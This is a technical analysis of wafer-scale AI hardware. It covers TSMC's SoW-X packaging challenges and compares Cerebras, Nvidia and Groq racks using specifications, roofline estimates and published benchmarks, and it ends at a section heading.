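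TSMC gives an even larger multiple for CoWoS packages, which are much smaller than a wafer. It expects a 2029 package to have 48 times as many processor transistors as a 2024 package, Tom's Hardware reports. The 2029 package would have 24 dies made on a future process, while the 2024 package has two made on the old 7 nm process, so a factor of 12 comes from the number of dies and a factor of 4 from smaller transistors. Multiples of 40 or 48 therefore don't show much about the benefit of using a whole wafer.

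### Warping, heat and current

Silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts when heated, so an assembly made from them tends to bend as it cools. For a gentle curve, the height of the bend is:

h ≈ L² / (8R)

Here L is the width and R is the radius of the curve. The height grows with the square of the width. A square CoWoS package with an area of 5.5 reticles is 69 mm wide, and one with an area of 40 reticles would be 185 mm wide. If the smaller package bends by 0.05 mm, the same curvature bends the larger one by 0.36 mm, several times the distance between neighbouring solder bumps. TSMC can hold the wafer flat while it attaches the dies, but the bumps then have to withstand the strain when TSMC releases the wafer. *TSMC's SoW Renaissance* (SEMIVISION, 2025) lists control of warping and the resins that go under and around the dies among the main technical issues for SoW.

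Tests on smaller packages suggest that cooling is more manageable. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, describe TSMC's experiments with a CoWoS package of 3.3 reticle areas, using heaters in place of processors. A conventional lid and cold plate, with water at 40°C, removed 1.9 to 2.3 kW of heat. TSMC then formed tiny silicon pillars on the backs of the dies and ran water between them at 8 litres a minute, which removed 5.3 kW.

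Per reticle area, the conventional method handled about 0.6 to 0.7 kW and the pillars 1.6 kW. SoW-X would produce about 0.43 kW per reticle area, and its processors would cover about the same share of the surface as the heaters did. Ordinary liquid cooling could therefore handle this heat density. TSMC still has to show that it can cool such a wide surface evenly and keep the cold plate in contact with a wafer that bends. If it uses the pillars, it also has to seal the water in around every die. The small package passed a moisture test without leaking.

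The processors need about 17,000 amperes if they run at one volt. Like Tesla and Cerebras, TSMC wants to lower the voltage as close to the dies as possible. It has developed an in-package voltage regulator that delivers five times as much power per unit of area as a separate chip on the circuit board. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC also plans to build capacitors with up to 2,500 nanofarads per square millimetre into the interposer.

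These capacitors supply current before the regulator can react to a sudden increase in work. If they filled the area under a reticle-sized die, their total capacitance would be about 2.1 millifarads, enough to supply an extra 1,000 amperes for about 0.1 microseconds while the voltage fell by 0.05 volts. TSMC describes the regulator and capacitors as part of CoWoS, so it can develop them on smaller packages first.

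### Assembling 96 parts without a failure

Tested parts can still fail during bonding, and SoW-X has 96 of them, counting 16 processors and 80 memory stacks. If each part independently survives assembly with probability p, the share of wafers with no failures is:

Y = p^96

At p = 99%, only 38% of the wafers would be perfect. TSMC probably does much better than that. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) cites a TSMC executive, Jun He, who said that yields for these packages were consistently above 98% and as high as 99% for some products. A package of this size can carry 12 HBM stacks. If it also has four other dies, for 16 parts in all, a yield of 98% implies that p is about 99.87%. SoW-X has six times as many parts, so its yield would be:

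0.98^6 ≈ 89%

This estimate is optimistic because a wider wafer warps more and puts more strain on every bond. A failed CoWoS package wastes 16 parts and a failed SoW-X wastes 96, so without repairs the share of parts lost rises from 2% to 11%. He also identified memory as one of the main bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, so customers would be reluctant to lose 80 HBM stacks to one bad bond.

Designers can avoid most of this loss if the system can run with a part missing. If SoW-X could tolerate one failure anywhere on the wafer, 99.3% of wafers would be usable at p = 99.87%, and 75% at p = 99%. A failed memory stack should be easier to tolerate than a failed processor, because a processor may also carry traffic between other processors.

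The same ability would matter once the wafer is in service. An operator can replace a faulty GPU board in a rack, but on SoW-X, hardened resin holds each die in place, and pulling one out could damage its neighbours or the wiring underneath. If 1% of parts failed each year, the average 96-part wafer would lose about one a year. The operator would then have to keep using the wafer with that part switched off, as Tesla could with its tile, or replace the whole wafer.

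### Dividing up the wafer

Designers of a system-on-wafer must decide how much of its area to use for HBM. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have used two sets of simulations to study this choice for training language models. Neither set tests SoW-X itself.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WATOS*, start from a wafer with about 40,000 square millimetres of usable area. In one layout, each processor has six memory dies, three on each side. Another layout has three dies on one side only, which makes room for a larger processor and faster links. A layout with even less memory leaves more of the processor's edge free for links to neighbouring processors.

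Memory and links to other processors both have to connect at the edge of the die. A die at the reticle limit has a perimeter of 118 mm. If an HBM stack takes up 11 mm of it, the five stacks per processor in SoW-X take up 55 mm, nearly half. The rest has to serve all the links to other processors. Adding memory therefore reduces bandwidth between processors, even if the wafer has room for it.

Wang and colleagues found that a moderate amount of memory per processor gave nearly the best training speed. With too little memory, the system has to discard intermediate results and recalculate them, while too much leaves smaller processors that exchange data more slowly. Moving the intermediate results to a host computer made training take 2.2 times as long, on average, as recalculating them, because the simulated connection carried only 160 GB per second.

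They also found that software written for GPUs can divide work inefficiently on a wafer. The recommended setting in Nvidia's Megatron training software split each layer among eight processors, but in the simulations with 32 and 64 processors, splitting it among four was faster because the data fitted the wafer's grid of links better. With the right division of work, 56 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 system spent 2.62 times as long on communication as a wafer of 56 processors with equal computing power. The gain in total training time would be smaller, since training also includes computation.

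Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fovea*, show that the best design also depends on the model: of the designs they compared on seven training workloads, none was best for all seven. Larger processor dies were not always better, partly because data has to travel further from the middle of the die to its edge. The longer wires take up more of the available wiring space, so fewer fit and the links to neighbouring dies become slower.

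Li and colleagues give a reason to treat such results, including those in WATOS, with caution. They evaluated designs with a quick model, which took 2.5 seconds per design, and a detailed network simulation, which took 2.8 hours. The two methods differed on which design was faster in 21% of pairs. On average, the quick model ranked about a tenth of all designs above the one that the detailed simulation ranked best. Even the detailed simulation is not a measurement of real hardware. Fovea also covers only wafers of identical dies with built-in memory, which excludes the separate HBM stacks of SoW-X.

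The lack of one best design is a commercial problem for TSMC's customers as well as a technical one, because a wafer takes years to develop and the models it has to run may change in the meantime. A customer who buys smaller packages can change the number of processors and the links between them much later.

### The delay to 2029

In 2024, TSMC described a system-on-wafer with HBM that it aimed to have ready in 2027. In April 2025, it gave the same year for volume production of SoW-X. A year later, it said it expected the technology in 2029. TSMC gave no reason for the change in its 2026 announcement and named no customer. The analyst Wang had already predicted in August 2025 that SoW-X would arrive around the end of the decade.

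The lack of a known customer may be part of the explanation. In 2025, TSMC's deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, named Cerebras and Tesla as companies pursuing wafer-sized systems, according to TrendForce's *Wafer-Level Packaging Showdown* (2025). But Cerebras doesn't need SoW-X for its current design, and Tesla has since chosen a smaller package for D3. PC Gamer expects the cost to limit SoW-X to a few customers. A customer would also have to design a processor, a cooling system and a server around a package that only TSMC makes.

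Technical problems could equally have caused the delay, since warping is harder to control and assembly yield is harder to maintain at this size. SoW-X is now due a year after a much larger version of CoWoS.

### Ordinary packages are catching up

The table shows TSMC's plans, based on its announcements and on Tom's Hardware's reports. The processor column lists the number of positions on the interposer, some of which may hold two stacked dies.

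| Package | Size in reticle areas | Production | Large processors | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 3.5 | 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| CoWoS | 5.5 | 2026 | – | up to 12 |
| CoWoS | 9.5 | 2027 | 4 | 12 or more |
| CoWoS | 14 | 2028 | about 10 | 20 |
| CoWoS | over 14 | 2029 | – | up to 24 |
| SoW-X | 40 | 2029 | 16 | 60–80 |

Two of the 14-reticle packages would together have about 20 large processors and 40 HBM stacks, compared with 16 processors in the published SoW-X design. Customers could get them a year earlier than SoW-X and replace one without discarding the other. SoW-X would still have more memory per processor and faster links among all its processors. Those links are its main remaining advantage, and their value depends on how much a model slows down when its data has to move between packages.

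TSMC presents SoW-X as a complement to CoWoS, but it is improving CoWoS quickly. According to TrendForce, TSMC has cut the development time for each CoWoS generation from about two years to one, and has nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years. SoW-X has a supply advantage if it needs no conventional substrate, because it then avoids the expected shortage of the insulating film used in those substrates. A 9.5-reticle CoWoS package, by contrast, needs a substrate of 120 by 150 mm.

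Making packages larger also wastes more of each wafer. A square interposer of 14 reticle areas is about 110 mm on a side, and only three fit on a round 300 mm wafer, covering 42 reticle areas, or about half of the wafer. TSMC could therefore make either three CoWoS interposers from a wafer or one SoW-X of nearly the same total area. A fault in one of the three interposers would not affect the others.

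Rectangular panels would waste less space than round wafers. TSMC is developing a panel version of CoWoS called CoPoS, and TrendForce reports that the industry expects volume production in 2028 or 2029. But TSMC doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest AI processors. *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (Shilov, 2026) reports that wafer-based packaging can reach 58 large dies in one package, compared with 16 processors in the 2025 design.

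Intel's alternative is EMIB-T, a newer version of its EMIB bridge packaging that doesn't use a large interposer. The bridges carry power as well as data, which Intel says reduces the voltage lost on the way to the dies by 68 to 80%. According to TrendForce, the maximum size is now more than 6 reticle areas and will rise to more than 12 by 2028, so Intel's plans are slightly behind TSMC's. Ahmad and colleagues consider EMIB-T the most credible competitor to CoWoS for large AI processors, and say that Google is expected to use it for a future version of its TPU, the AI chip it designs for its own data centres.

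Intel has also shown a test package 240 mm on a side, with an area of about 67 reticles, so a wafer-sized package may not require a wafer. But Ahmad and colleagues saw the sample at ECTC and found it severely warped.

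## A wafer rack beside a GPU rack on paper

SoW-X is years away, but customers can already choose between a rack of wafers and a rack of GPUs. Cerebras's CS-4 holds three WSE-3 Turbos. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and connects them through NVLink switches into one scale-up domain, so they can work on a single model almost as one machine. By their makers' specifications, the CS-4 has more than 90 times the memory bandwidth of the Nvidia rack, but the Nvidia rack has more than 150 times the memory capacity and computes 3 to 27 times as fast, depending on the number format.

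### The specifications

The table includes three other machines. The GB300 NVL72 is the Nvidia rack that preceded Vera Rubin. The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 ordinary-sized chips that, like Cerebras's wafer, keep their working data in SRAM. A Dojo tile is much smaller than a rack, so only its per-kilowatt figures are comparable with the others.

The numbers in brackets are per kilowatt. An asterisk marks an estimate or a value calculated from other specifications. Link bandwidths are for one direction only.

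| | CS-4 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX | Dojo tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 3 wafers | 72 GPUs | 72 GPUs | 256 chips | 25 chips |
| Power, kW | 130* | 227* | 138* | 154* (chips only) | 15 |
| Dense 16-bit compute, petaflop/s | 94* (0.72) | 288 (1.3) | 180* (1.3) | – | 9 (0.6) |
| Dense 8-bit compute, petaflop/s | 94* (0.72) | 1,260 (5.6) | 360* (2.6) | 315 (2.0) | – |
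| Dense 4-bit compute, petaflop/s | – | 2,520 (11) | 1,080* (7.8) | – | – |
| Memory capacity, GB | 132 (1.0) | 20,700 (91) | 20,700 (150) | 128 (0.8) | 11 (0.7) |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 129,600 (1,000) | 1,400 (6.2) | 576* (4.2) | 40,000 (260) | – |
| Between processors, TB/s | 0.9 (0.007) | 108 (0.48) | 65 (0.47) | 320 (2.1) | 160* (11) |
| Out of the unit, TB/s | 0.9 (0.007) | 16 (0.07) | 7* (0.05) | 3* (0.02) | 18 (1.2) |

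The CS-4's compute figure is based on the 8:1 sparsity ratio that best fits the WSE-3's hardware. With the lower published estimate, it would be 75 petaflop/s. Xie and colleagues report the same dense rate for the WSE-3 with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so the table repeats it. The CS-4's two link figures are the same because its wafers use the same ports to connect to each other and to the outside world.

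The Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia's current product page, and some are lower than those in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. Memory bandwidth has fallen from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s, and NVLink bandwidth, counted in both directions, from 260 to 216 TB/s. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) had expected the first memory to be slower than Nvidia wanted, because Nvidia had asked its suppliers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard. Most of the GB300 column is calculated from the ratios that Chu, Patel and Nishball give between Nvidia's generations.

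Power is the least certain row. Nvidia's specifications don't include a power figure for the Vera Rubin rack. The 227 kW comes from *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, by the server maker Supermicro, which sizes its liquid cooling for that much heat. The figure is therefore probably closer to a maximum than an average. According to Chu and colleagues, operators can run each GPU at up to 2,300 watts or at a more efficient 1,800 watts. The higher setting raises the rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. If 227 kW corresponds to the higher setting, the rack would draw about 190 kW at the lower one.

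The comparison depends just as much on what counts as part of the rack. Nvidia says a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 180 kW for every 72, which must mean the operator limits the GPUs' power. Supermicro allows 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs and the equipment around them, or 312 kW for every 72. Even at 312 kW, Vera Rubin would exceed the CS-4 in dense 16-bit compute per kilowatt.

The other power figures are rougher. The CS-4 figure is the middle of the range that Xie and colleagues estimate, and ServeTheHome's guess of 54 kW per wafer would raise it to 162 kW. The GB300 figure is calculated by assuming that its 72 GPUs, at 1,400 watts each, use 73% of the rack's power, the same share as Vera Rubin's GPUs. The LPX figure counts only the chips, at 600 watts each. More Than Moore, which could not confirm the 600-watt number, attributes it to an unnamed analyst in *NVIDIA Introduces Groq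 LP30 and LPX Nodes*.

### How to get almost any ratio

At dense rates, Vera Rubin is about 3 times as fast as the CS-4 at 16 bits (288 petaflop/s versus 94) and 13 times as fast at 8 bits. Cerebras advertises 750 petaflop/s for the CS-4, but a footnote in StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* marks this as a sparse FP16 (16-bit floating-point) rate. Nvidia's largest number for Vera Rubin, 3,600 petaflop/s, is also sparse but uses FP4, a 4-bit format. Comparing one machine's sparse rate with the other's dense 16-bit rate can make the CS-4 look 2.6 times as fast as Vera Rubin, or Vera Rubin look 38 times as fast as the CS-4.

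The two sparse figures are based on different amounts of sparsity. Cerebras's number requires about seven of every eight weights to be zero, while Nvidia's sparse rate is only 1.4 times its dense one. Nvidia's earlier GPUs could skip zeros only if exactly two of every four values were zero, and Chu and colleagues say that programmers mostly ignored the feature because forcing values to zero made models less accurate. Rubin instead detects zeros already in the data and removes them during computation. Many engineers still doubt that it will get close to the advertised rate.

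The number format matters because a multiplier for short numbers takes up less silicon. In Rubin, Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. The 4-bit rate is useful for models that tolerate such low precision, as Kimi K3's experts do. Cerebras can also store weights in 4 bits, which saves scarce SRAM, but it has published no faster rate for calculating with them. An operator serving a 4-bit model therefore gets much more arithmetic from Nvidia's rack than the 16-bit comparison suggests.

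Memory bandwidth produces the most striking ratio. Cerebras says that the WSE-3 Turbo has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Rubin, and the division is correct for one wafer and one GPU:

43,200 TB/s / 22 TB/s ≈ 2,000

But a wafer uses about 20 times as much power as a GPU. Between racks, the ratio is 93, or about 160 per kilowatt. For a single user, it may be smaller still. When Cerebras spreads a model over several wafers, each token passes through them in turn, so a request can use the bandwidth of only one wafer at a time. Nvidia can split each layer among all 72 GPUs and use all of their HBM at once. That leaves a ratio of 43,200 to 1,400, or 31. (Cerebras advertises inference up to 30 times as fast as on GPUs, but that number comes from benchmarks and the match is probably a coincidence.)

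GPUs also have SRAM, which the comparison leaves out. A Rubin GPU has 224 cores running at 2.38 GHz. If each core can read 128 bytes per cycle from its own SRAM, as on Nvidia's earlier GPUs, the rack's total is about 4.9 petabytes per second, and the CS-4 has about 26 times as much SRAM bandwidth. The GPUs' SRAM is far too small to hold a large model, though, so they have to refill it from HBM. The wafer's main advantage is that it has enough SRAM to keep weights there permanently.

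The comparison between the wafer's mesh and NVLink is the least meaningful. Cerebras gives the on-wafer bandwidth of a CS-4 as 160.5 PB/s, about 740 times Nvidia's 216 TB/s. Cerebras's figure is the total for all links between neighbouring cores, most of which carry data a fraction of a millimetre, while Nvidia's includes only traffic that leaves a GPU, not data moving through the wiring inside it.

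A fairer test is how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other. On one Turbo, the mesh provides 53.5 petabytes per second for 900,000 cores, or about 59 GB per second for each core. Divided among four neighbours, that is 15 GB per second per link. A line down the middle of a roughly square grid cuts about 950 links:

950 × 15 GB/s ≈ 14 TB/s

In the Nvidia rack, 36 GPUs can each send 1.5 TB/s to the other 36, for a total of 54 TB/s. The GPU rack is therefore better than the wafer at moving large amounts of data between distant parts of the machine, but worse at moving data between neighbours.

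### How much power short links save

The energy figures for links are mostly design targets and modelling assumptions, so they are only rough guides. *MoEntwine* and *Switch-Less Dragonfly on Wafers* both use about 0.1 picojoules per bit for short links on silicon. For UCIe, an industry standard for connecting dies within a package, the target is 0.25 with the finest kinds of packaging. *MoEntwine* gives 1.3 for NVLink, which matches Nvidia's figure for NVLink-C2C, a short link between neighbouring chips. Ordinary NVLink probably uses more, because it has to drive signals across the rack through connectors and copper cables. *Switch-Less Dragonfly on Wafers* assumes 20 picojoules per bit for long links.

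At full speed, the 72 GPUs send 108 TB, or 864 trillion bits, per second. Each bit crosses two links, one to a switch and one from it. At 1.3 and 20 picojoules per link, the power is:

864 × 10^12 × 2 × 1.3 × 10^-12 ≈ 2 kW

864 × 10^12 × 2 × 20 × 10^-12 ≈ 35 kW

That is between 1% and 15% of 227 kW. The upper figure is probably much too high for a link that stays within the rack. Real programs also don't send data at full speed all the time, although an idle link still uses some power.

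The wafer doesn't save all of this, because the energy it uses to move a bit grows with distance. If moving a bit across one printed field takes 0.1 picojoules, moving it across 12 fields takes 1.2 picojoules, nearly as much as sending it over one NVLink-C2C connection. The wafer's links are therefore likely to save a few percent of the rack's power, unless the program sends an unusual amount of data between processors.

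Memory probably offers a larger saving. Published figures for reading HBM are around 4 picojoules per bit. At 1,400 TB per second, that comes to 45 kW, or about 20% of the Nvidia rack's power. The CS-4 can read about 10^18 bits per second from its SRAM. Even if those reads used all of its 130 kW, each bit would take no more than 0.125 picojoules, about a thirtieth of the figure for HBM.

Batching reduces the benefit. A GPU that reads a weight once for 100 users uses only 0.04 picojoules per bit per user. The saving in memory energy is therefore greatest when a machine serves a few users at high speed, which is also when the wafer's bandwidth advantage is largest.

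Even with both savings, the CS-4 has no more dense compute per kilowatt than Vera Rubin, partly because Rubin is made on a 3 nm process and Cerebras still uses 5 nm. The specifications alone aren't enough to separate the effects of the process, the small cores and the uncut wafer.

### One model on four racks

A roofline calculation shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. The highest possible rate is the smaller of two numbers:

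rate = min(peak compute, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, fits in all of these racks. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 31 GB and would even fit on a single wafer. In decode for one user, the processor performs two operations with each weight, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte and each token takes 62 billion operations. This calculation doesn't yet include the KV cache, which adds more.

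In single-user decode, Vera Rubin's HBM can supply enough data for only 1,400 × 2 = 2,800 teraflop/s (2.8 petaflop/s), which is 0.2% of the rack's 8-bit peak. The SRAM on one WSE-3 Turbo could supply enough for 86 petaflop/s, but the wafer can perform only 31, so it is one of the few machines limited by arithmetic in this case.

The prefill column in the table is for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The processors use each weight 10,000 times each time they read it, so arithmetic speed limits all four machines. The CS-4's three wafers work on different parts of the prompt at the same time.

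| | Reading the weights, one token | Arithmetic, one token | Limit in decode | Prefill, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-4 | 0.7 µs | 2.0 µs | Arithmetic | 6.6 ms |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 22 µs | 0.05 µs | HBM | 0.5 ms |
| GB300 NVL72 | 54 µs | 0.2 µs | HBM | 1.7 ms |
| Groq 3 LPX | 0.8 µs | 0.2 µs | SRAM | 2.0 ms |

On paper, the CS-4 generates tokens for a single user 11 times as fast as Vera Rubin but takes 13 times as long to process the prompt. This is a good reason to use both kinds of machine, as in Cerebras's arrangements with AMD, Nvidia and Amazon. However, Xie and colleagues point out that the operator of a mixed system fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when placing the order. If users' prompts or answers get longer, one side will sit idle, whereas a fleet of GPUs can switch between the two jobs.

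The wafer's lead in decode also shrinks as the batch grows. Vera Rubin can serve up to about 450 requests with one 22-microsecond reading of the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. The CS-4 has no spare arithmetic, so every additional request takes time. With all three wafers busy, that is about 0.66 microseconds per request:

22 µs / 0.66 µs ≈ 33 requests

Beyond 33 simultaneous requests, Vera Rubin produces more tokens per second in total than the CS-4. Long texts raise this threshold, because the GPUs have to read a separate cache for each request. At 1 GB per cache, each request adds 0.7 microseconds on Vera Rubin, slightly more than the wafers need for the weights' arithmetic. But after storing the model, the CS-4 has room for only about 100 such caches, while Vera Rubin has room for about 20,000.

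All of these times are far too short to be realistic. In one test that Nvidia reports, an LPX system took about 290 microseconds per token on this model, hundreds of times the limit in the table. The test used 100,000 tokens of context, but reading a longer cache from SRAM can't account for a gap that large. Most of the 290 microseconds must go to things the roofline leaves out, such as waiting for messages.

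Suppose a model has 60 layers and its processors have to combine partial results twice per layer, so each token needs 120 exchanges. If each exchange took 1 microsecond, which is optimistic for GPUs, they would add 120 microseconds, more than five times as long as Vera Rubin takes to read the weights. On the wafer, a message that crosses 1,000 cores, at one core per cycle and about 2.2 GHz, takes 0.45 microseconds, so 120 of them would take 54 microseconds, compared with 2 microseconds of arithmetic. Programmers can reduce this delay by keeping each layer in a small part of the grid.

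### Fast SRAM without a giant chip

Vera Rubin differs from the CS-4 in both its memory and the size of its processors, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains the wafer's speed in decode. The Groq 3 LPX is a better test. Nvidia gained the design by licensing Groq's technology and hiring most of its staff, beginning in December 2025. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth. According to Nvidia, a rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM and 40 PB/s of bandwidth.

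That is almost the same capacity as the CS-4's and about a third of its bandwidth. The LPX has 29 times Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth, and the CS-4 has 93 times. A rack of ordinary-sized SRAM chips can therefore provide most of the advantage over HBM.

Cerebras's remaining factor of three doesn't seem to depend on the uncut wafer either. Cerebras gets it by reading more data per second from each gigabyte of SRAM, using very many small memory banks and the Turbo's doubled clock speed. A designer could do the same on separate chips. In the Gemma example, the extra bandwidth doesn't help because the wafer reaches its arithmetic limit first. On paper, the LPX is about two and a half times as fast as the wafer for one user.

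The wafer avoids a lot of communication between chips. Gemma's 31 GB would fit on one wafer but would need at least 62 of Groq's chips, and chips working on the same layer have to exchange results constantly. For a single user, these messages are small. Sending a 5,000-byte vector at a chip's full bandwidth takes only 3 or 4 nanoseconds, so setting up the transfer takes nearly all of the time.

Groq's design is meant to reduce that setup time. In an ordinary network, a chip may have to request data, wait for confirmation and wait for a link that other messages are using. On the LPX, the compiler schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. It can do this because the chips have no unpredictable hardware such as automatic caches. A chip sends each 320-byte block as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle it arrives. Transfers can therefore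 start before a matrix multiplication has finished. Chips also forward data for one another, so the rack needs no separate switches for this traffic.

The LPX has about 350 times the CS-4's bandwidth between processors. Groq can split one layer among many chips, while Cerebras has to keep each layer on a single wafer. Leaving the wafer uncut therefore makes communication easier up to 44 GB and harder beyond that.

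Neither design solves the shortage of memory. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill about 12 racks of either kind. Nvidia also puts 12 TB of ordinary DRAM in each LPX rack, but decode would lose most of its speed if it had to read the weights from there. Nvidia addresses the shortage by splitting the work inside each layer. Vera Rubin GPUs keep the KV cache in their HBM and calculate attention, while the LPX runs the experts from SRAM. The two racks exchange intermediate results for every token.

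Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras claims to support this arrangement too. Longer caches would then not reduce the space for weights on the wafer, but the delay could be a problem. K3 has 24 full-attention layers, and each would need a transfer to the GPUs and another back. A CS-4 needs 3 microseconds to send data through a switch, so the 48 transfers would take 144 microseconds, or about 14% of the time available per token at 1,000 tokens per second. The GPUs would also need time to compute attention.

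Nvidia's own presentation of the LPX suggests that relying on SRAM reduces energy efficiency even without a wafer. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) describes performance curves in which moving more of the work to Groq's chips speeds up each user's answer by up to five times but reduces total tokens per watt. GPUs remain the most efficient choice when users can wait. The same trade-off applies to Cerebras's wafers because they also use a lot of expensive silicon to store relatively little data.

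## What tests of speed, energy and cost have found

Tests support the predictions that a wafer-scale processor generates answers for a single user far faster than GPUs but processes prompts more slowly. However, its speed advantage in real programs is much smaller than its advantage in memory bandwidth, and its energy savings are smaller still. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons with older GPUs or from Cerebras itself.

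### One user on a wafer and on a GPU

He and colleagues compared Cerebras's WSE-2 with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. TSMC makes both on its 7 nm process, so neither benefits from newer transistors. The researchers timed whole language models. They also separately timed multiplying a matrix by a vector, as in single-user decode, and multiplying two matrices, as in prefill. The matrices in the table measure about 32,000 by 32,000.

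| Test | WSE-2 | A100 | Wafer's speed, A100 = 1 | Wafer's work per joule, A100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix times vector | 0.002 ms | 1.23 ms | 606 | 22 |
| Matrix times matrix | 34 ms | 282 ms | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, whole model | 2,480 tokens/s | 78 tokens/s | 32 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, whole model | 1,848 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 39 | 1.7 |

The WSE-2 has about 7,000 times the A100's memory bandwidth, but even the simplest decode operation ran only 606 times as fast. In tests by He and colleagues, the cores couldn't fully overlap reading with calculating, those near the edge were underused, and messages still took time to cross the mesh. Whole models fell further short of the bandwidth advantage because each core has only 48 KB of memory, so the software had to place different layers in different regions of the wafer. A single request uses one region at a time, which cut utilisation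 by a factor of five.

Running Llama 3 8B at 2,480 tokens per second takes about 40 teraflop/s, or 0.5% of the WSE-2's dense rate. The A100 used about 0.4% of its dense rate. Nearly all of the arithmetic units on both chips were therefore idle, despite the WSE-2's fast SRAM.

Enlarging the wafer's decode region from 420 by 420 cores to 660 by 660 slowed Llama 3 8B from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second, because messages had to travel further. Software made a much bigger difference. With T10, a compiler designed for a different many-core chip, the same wafer produced only 95 tokens per second, barely more than the A100.

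The energy result might not hold if the A100 served several requests at once. It seems to have served only one at a time, which is the least efficient way to use it. The wafer could also serve more requests, and filling its idle regions might raise its output as much as fivefold. But a GPU gains more from batching, and by a rough calculation, an A100 serving about ten requests at once would match a fully used wafer in tokens per joule.

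The result also depends on the power assumed for each machine. Dividing the speed ratios by the energy ratios implies that He and colleagues assumed the wafer draws 22 to 27 times as much power as the A100. A CS-2, the system that houses the WSE-2, draws up to 23 kW, which is 57 times the A100's maximum of 400 watts. At that ratio, the wafer would produce only 55 to 67% as many tokens per joule as the GPU. Including each A100's share of its server's power raises its figure to about 800 watts and lowers the ratio to 28, at which the wafer would produce slightly more tokens per joule than the GPU.

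### A newer wafer against the same old GPU

In *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (2026), Hu, Zhong and colleagues from Stevens Institute of Technology and Argonne National Laboratory measured the WSE-3 and a cluster of A100s separately, then simulated how they would work together. They used Argonne's machines and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

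In prefill, the GPUs had higher throughput at every prompt length. The WSE-3 assigns different operations to different regions, and the busiest region delays the others. Large matrices also don't always fit the grid. In a snapshot of the wafer at work, only a small share of the cores were more than 90% busy. These results are normalised, so it isn't clear how many A100s would match one wafer.

In decode, the wafer finished each step in tens of microseconds, while the GPUs took tens of milliseconds, or hundreds with long contexts. The wafer's figure implies more than 10,000 tokens per second for each user, which is hard to reconcile with other tests. Cerebras has served Llama 3.1 70B at about 2,100 tokens per second, or 480 microseconds per token. Hu and colleagues may have measured the interval between outputs from a full pipeline, or left out part of the work. Their result is much better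 evidence that the wafer is faster than of how much faster it is.

A current Rubin GPU reads memory about 14 times as fast as the 40 GB A100 and does dense 16-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. Against current hardware, the wafer would therefore have a smaller lead in decode and a larger deficit in prefill, although the WSE-3 Turbo would recover a factor of two in both stages.

### What customers have seen

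The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures the speed of AI services as a customer would. TensorFeed reports that the firm measured 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras and 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Nvidia used one server with eight GPUs and software tuned to serve a single user quickly. Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast, a far smaller advantage than it usually advertises.

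At 8 bits per weight, Maverick needs at least ten wafers, which would draw about 230 kW in CS-3 systems, compared with about 14 kW for the Nvidia server. Calculating energy per token would also require each system's total output, which a test of one user's speed doesn't measure because the wafers can work on many requests at once.

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode shows that wafer-scale hardware can also speed up a frontier model in commercial use. The Next Web reports that the mode went live in August 2026 and runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware about 14 times as fast as the ordinary mode. If the ordinary mode produced 100 tokens per second, which Xie and colleagues consider realistic for Blackwell GPUs under a normal load, Ultrafast would produce about 1,400. But this compares two products, and operators choose the speed of an ordinary service partly to save money by batching many users together.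 A GPU service tuned for speed would narrow the gap.

### A million cores and 800,000 atoms

In molecular dynamics, as in language models, each step has to wait for the last. The program simulates a material by calculating the forces between neighbouring atoms, moving each atom a tiny distance, and repeating. Useful simulations may need billions of steps. Adding processors soon stops helping, because each one has so little to calculate that it spends most of its time waiting for messages.

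In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024), Santos, Moore and colleagues from Cerebras and several US national laboratories ran molecular dynamics simulations on the WSE-2, giving each atom its own core. The wafer simulated up to 800,000 atoms at more than 270,000 steps per second, 179 times as fast as Frontier, a GPU-based supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The team also reported using much less energy per step.

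This gain is much larger than in the language-model tests, and the problem suits the hardware unusually well. Atoms in a metal mostly affect their near neighbours, so messages on the wafer travel only a short way. Frontier could also run many separate simulations at once, which would raise its total output without making any single one finish sooner. The wafer's advantage is in the time to finish one long simulation, much as in single-user decode.

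### Recomputing an advantage per watt

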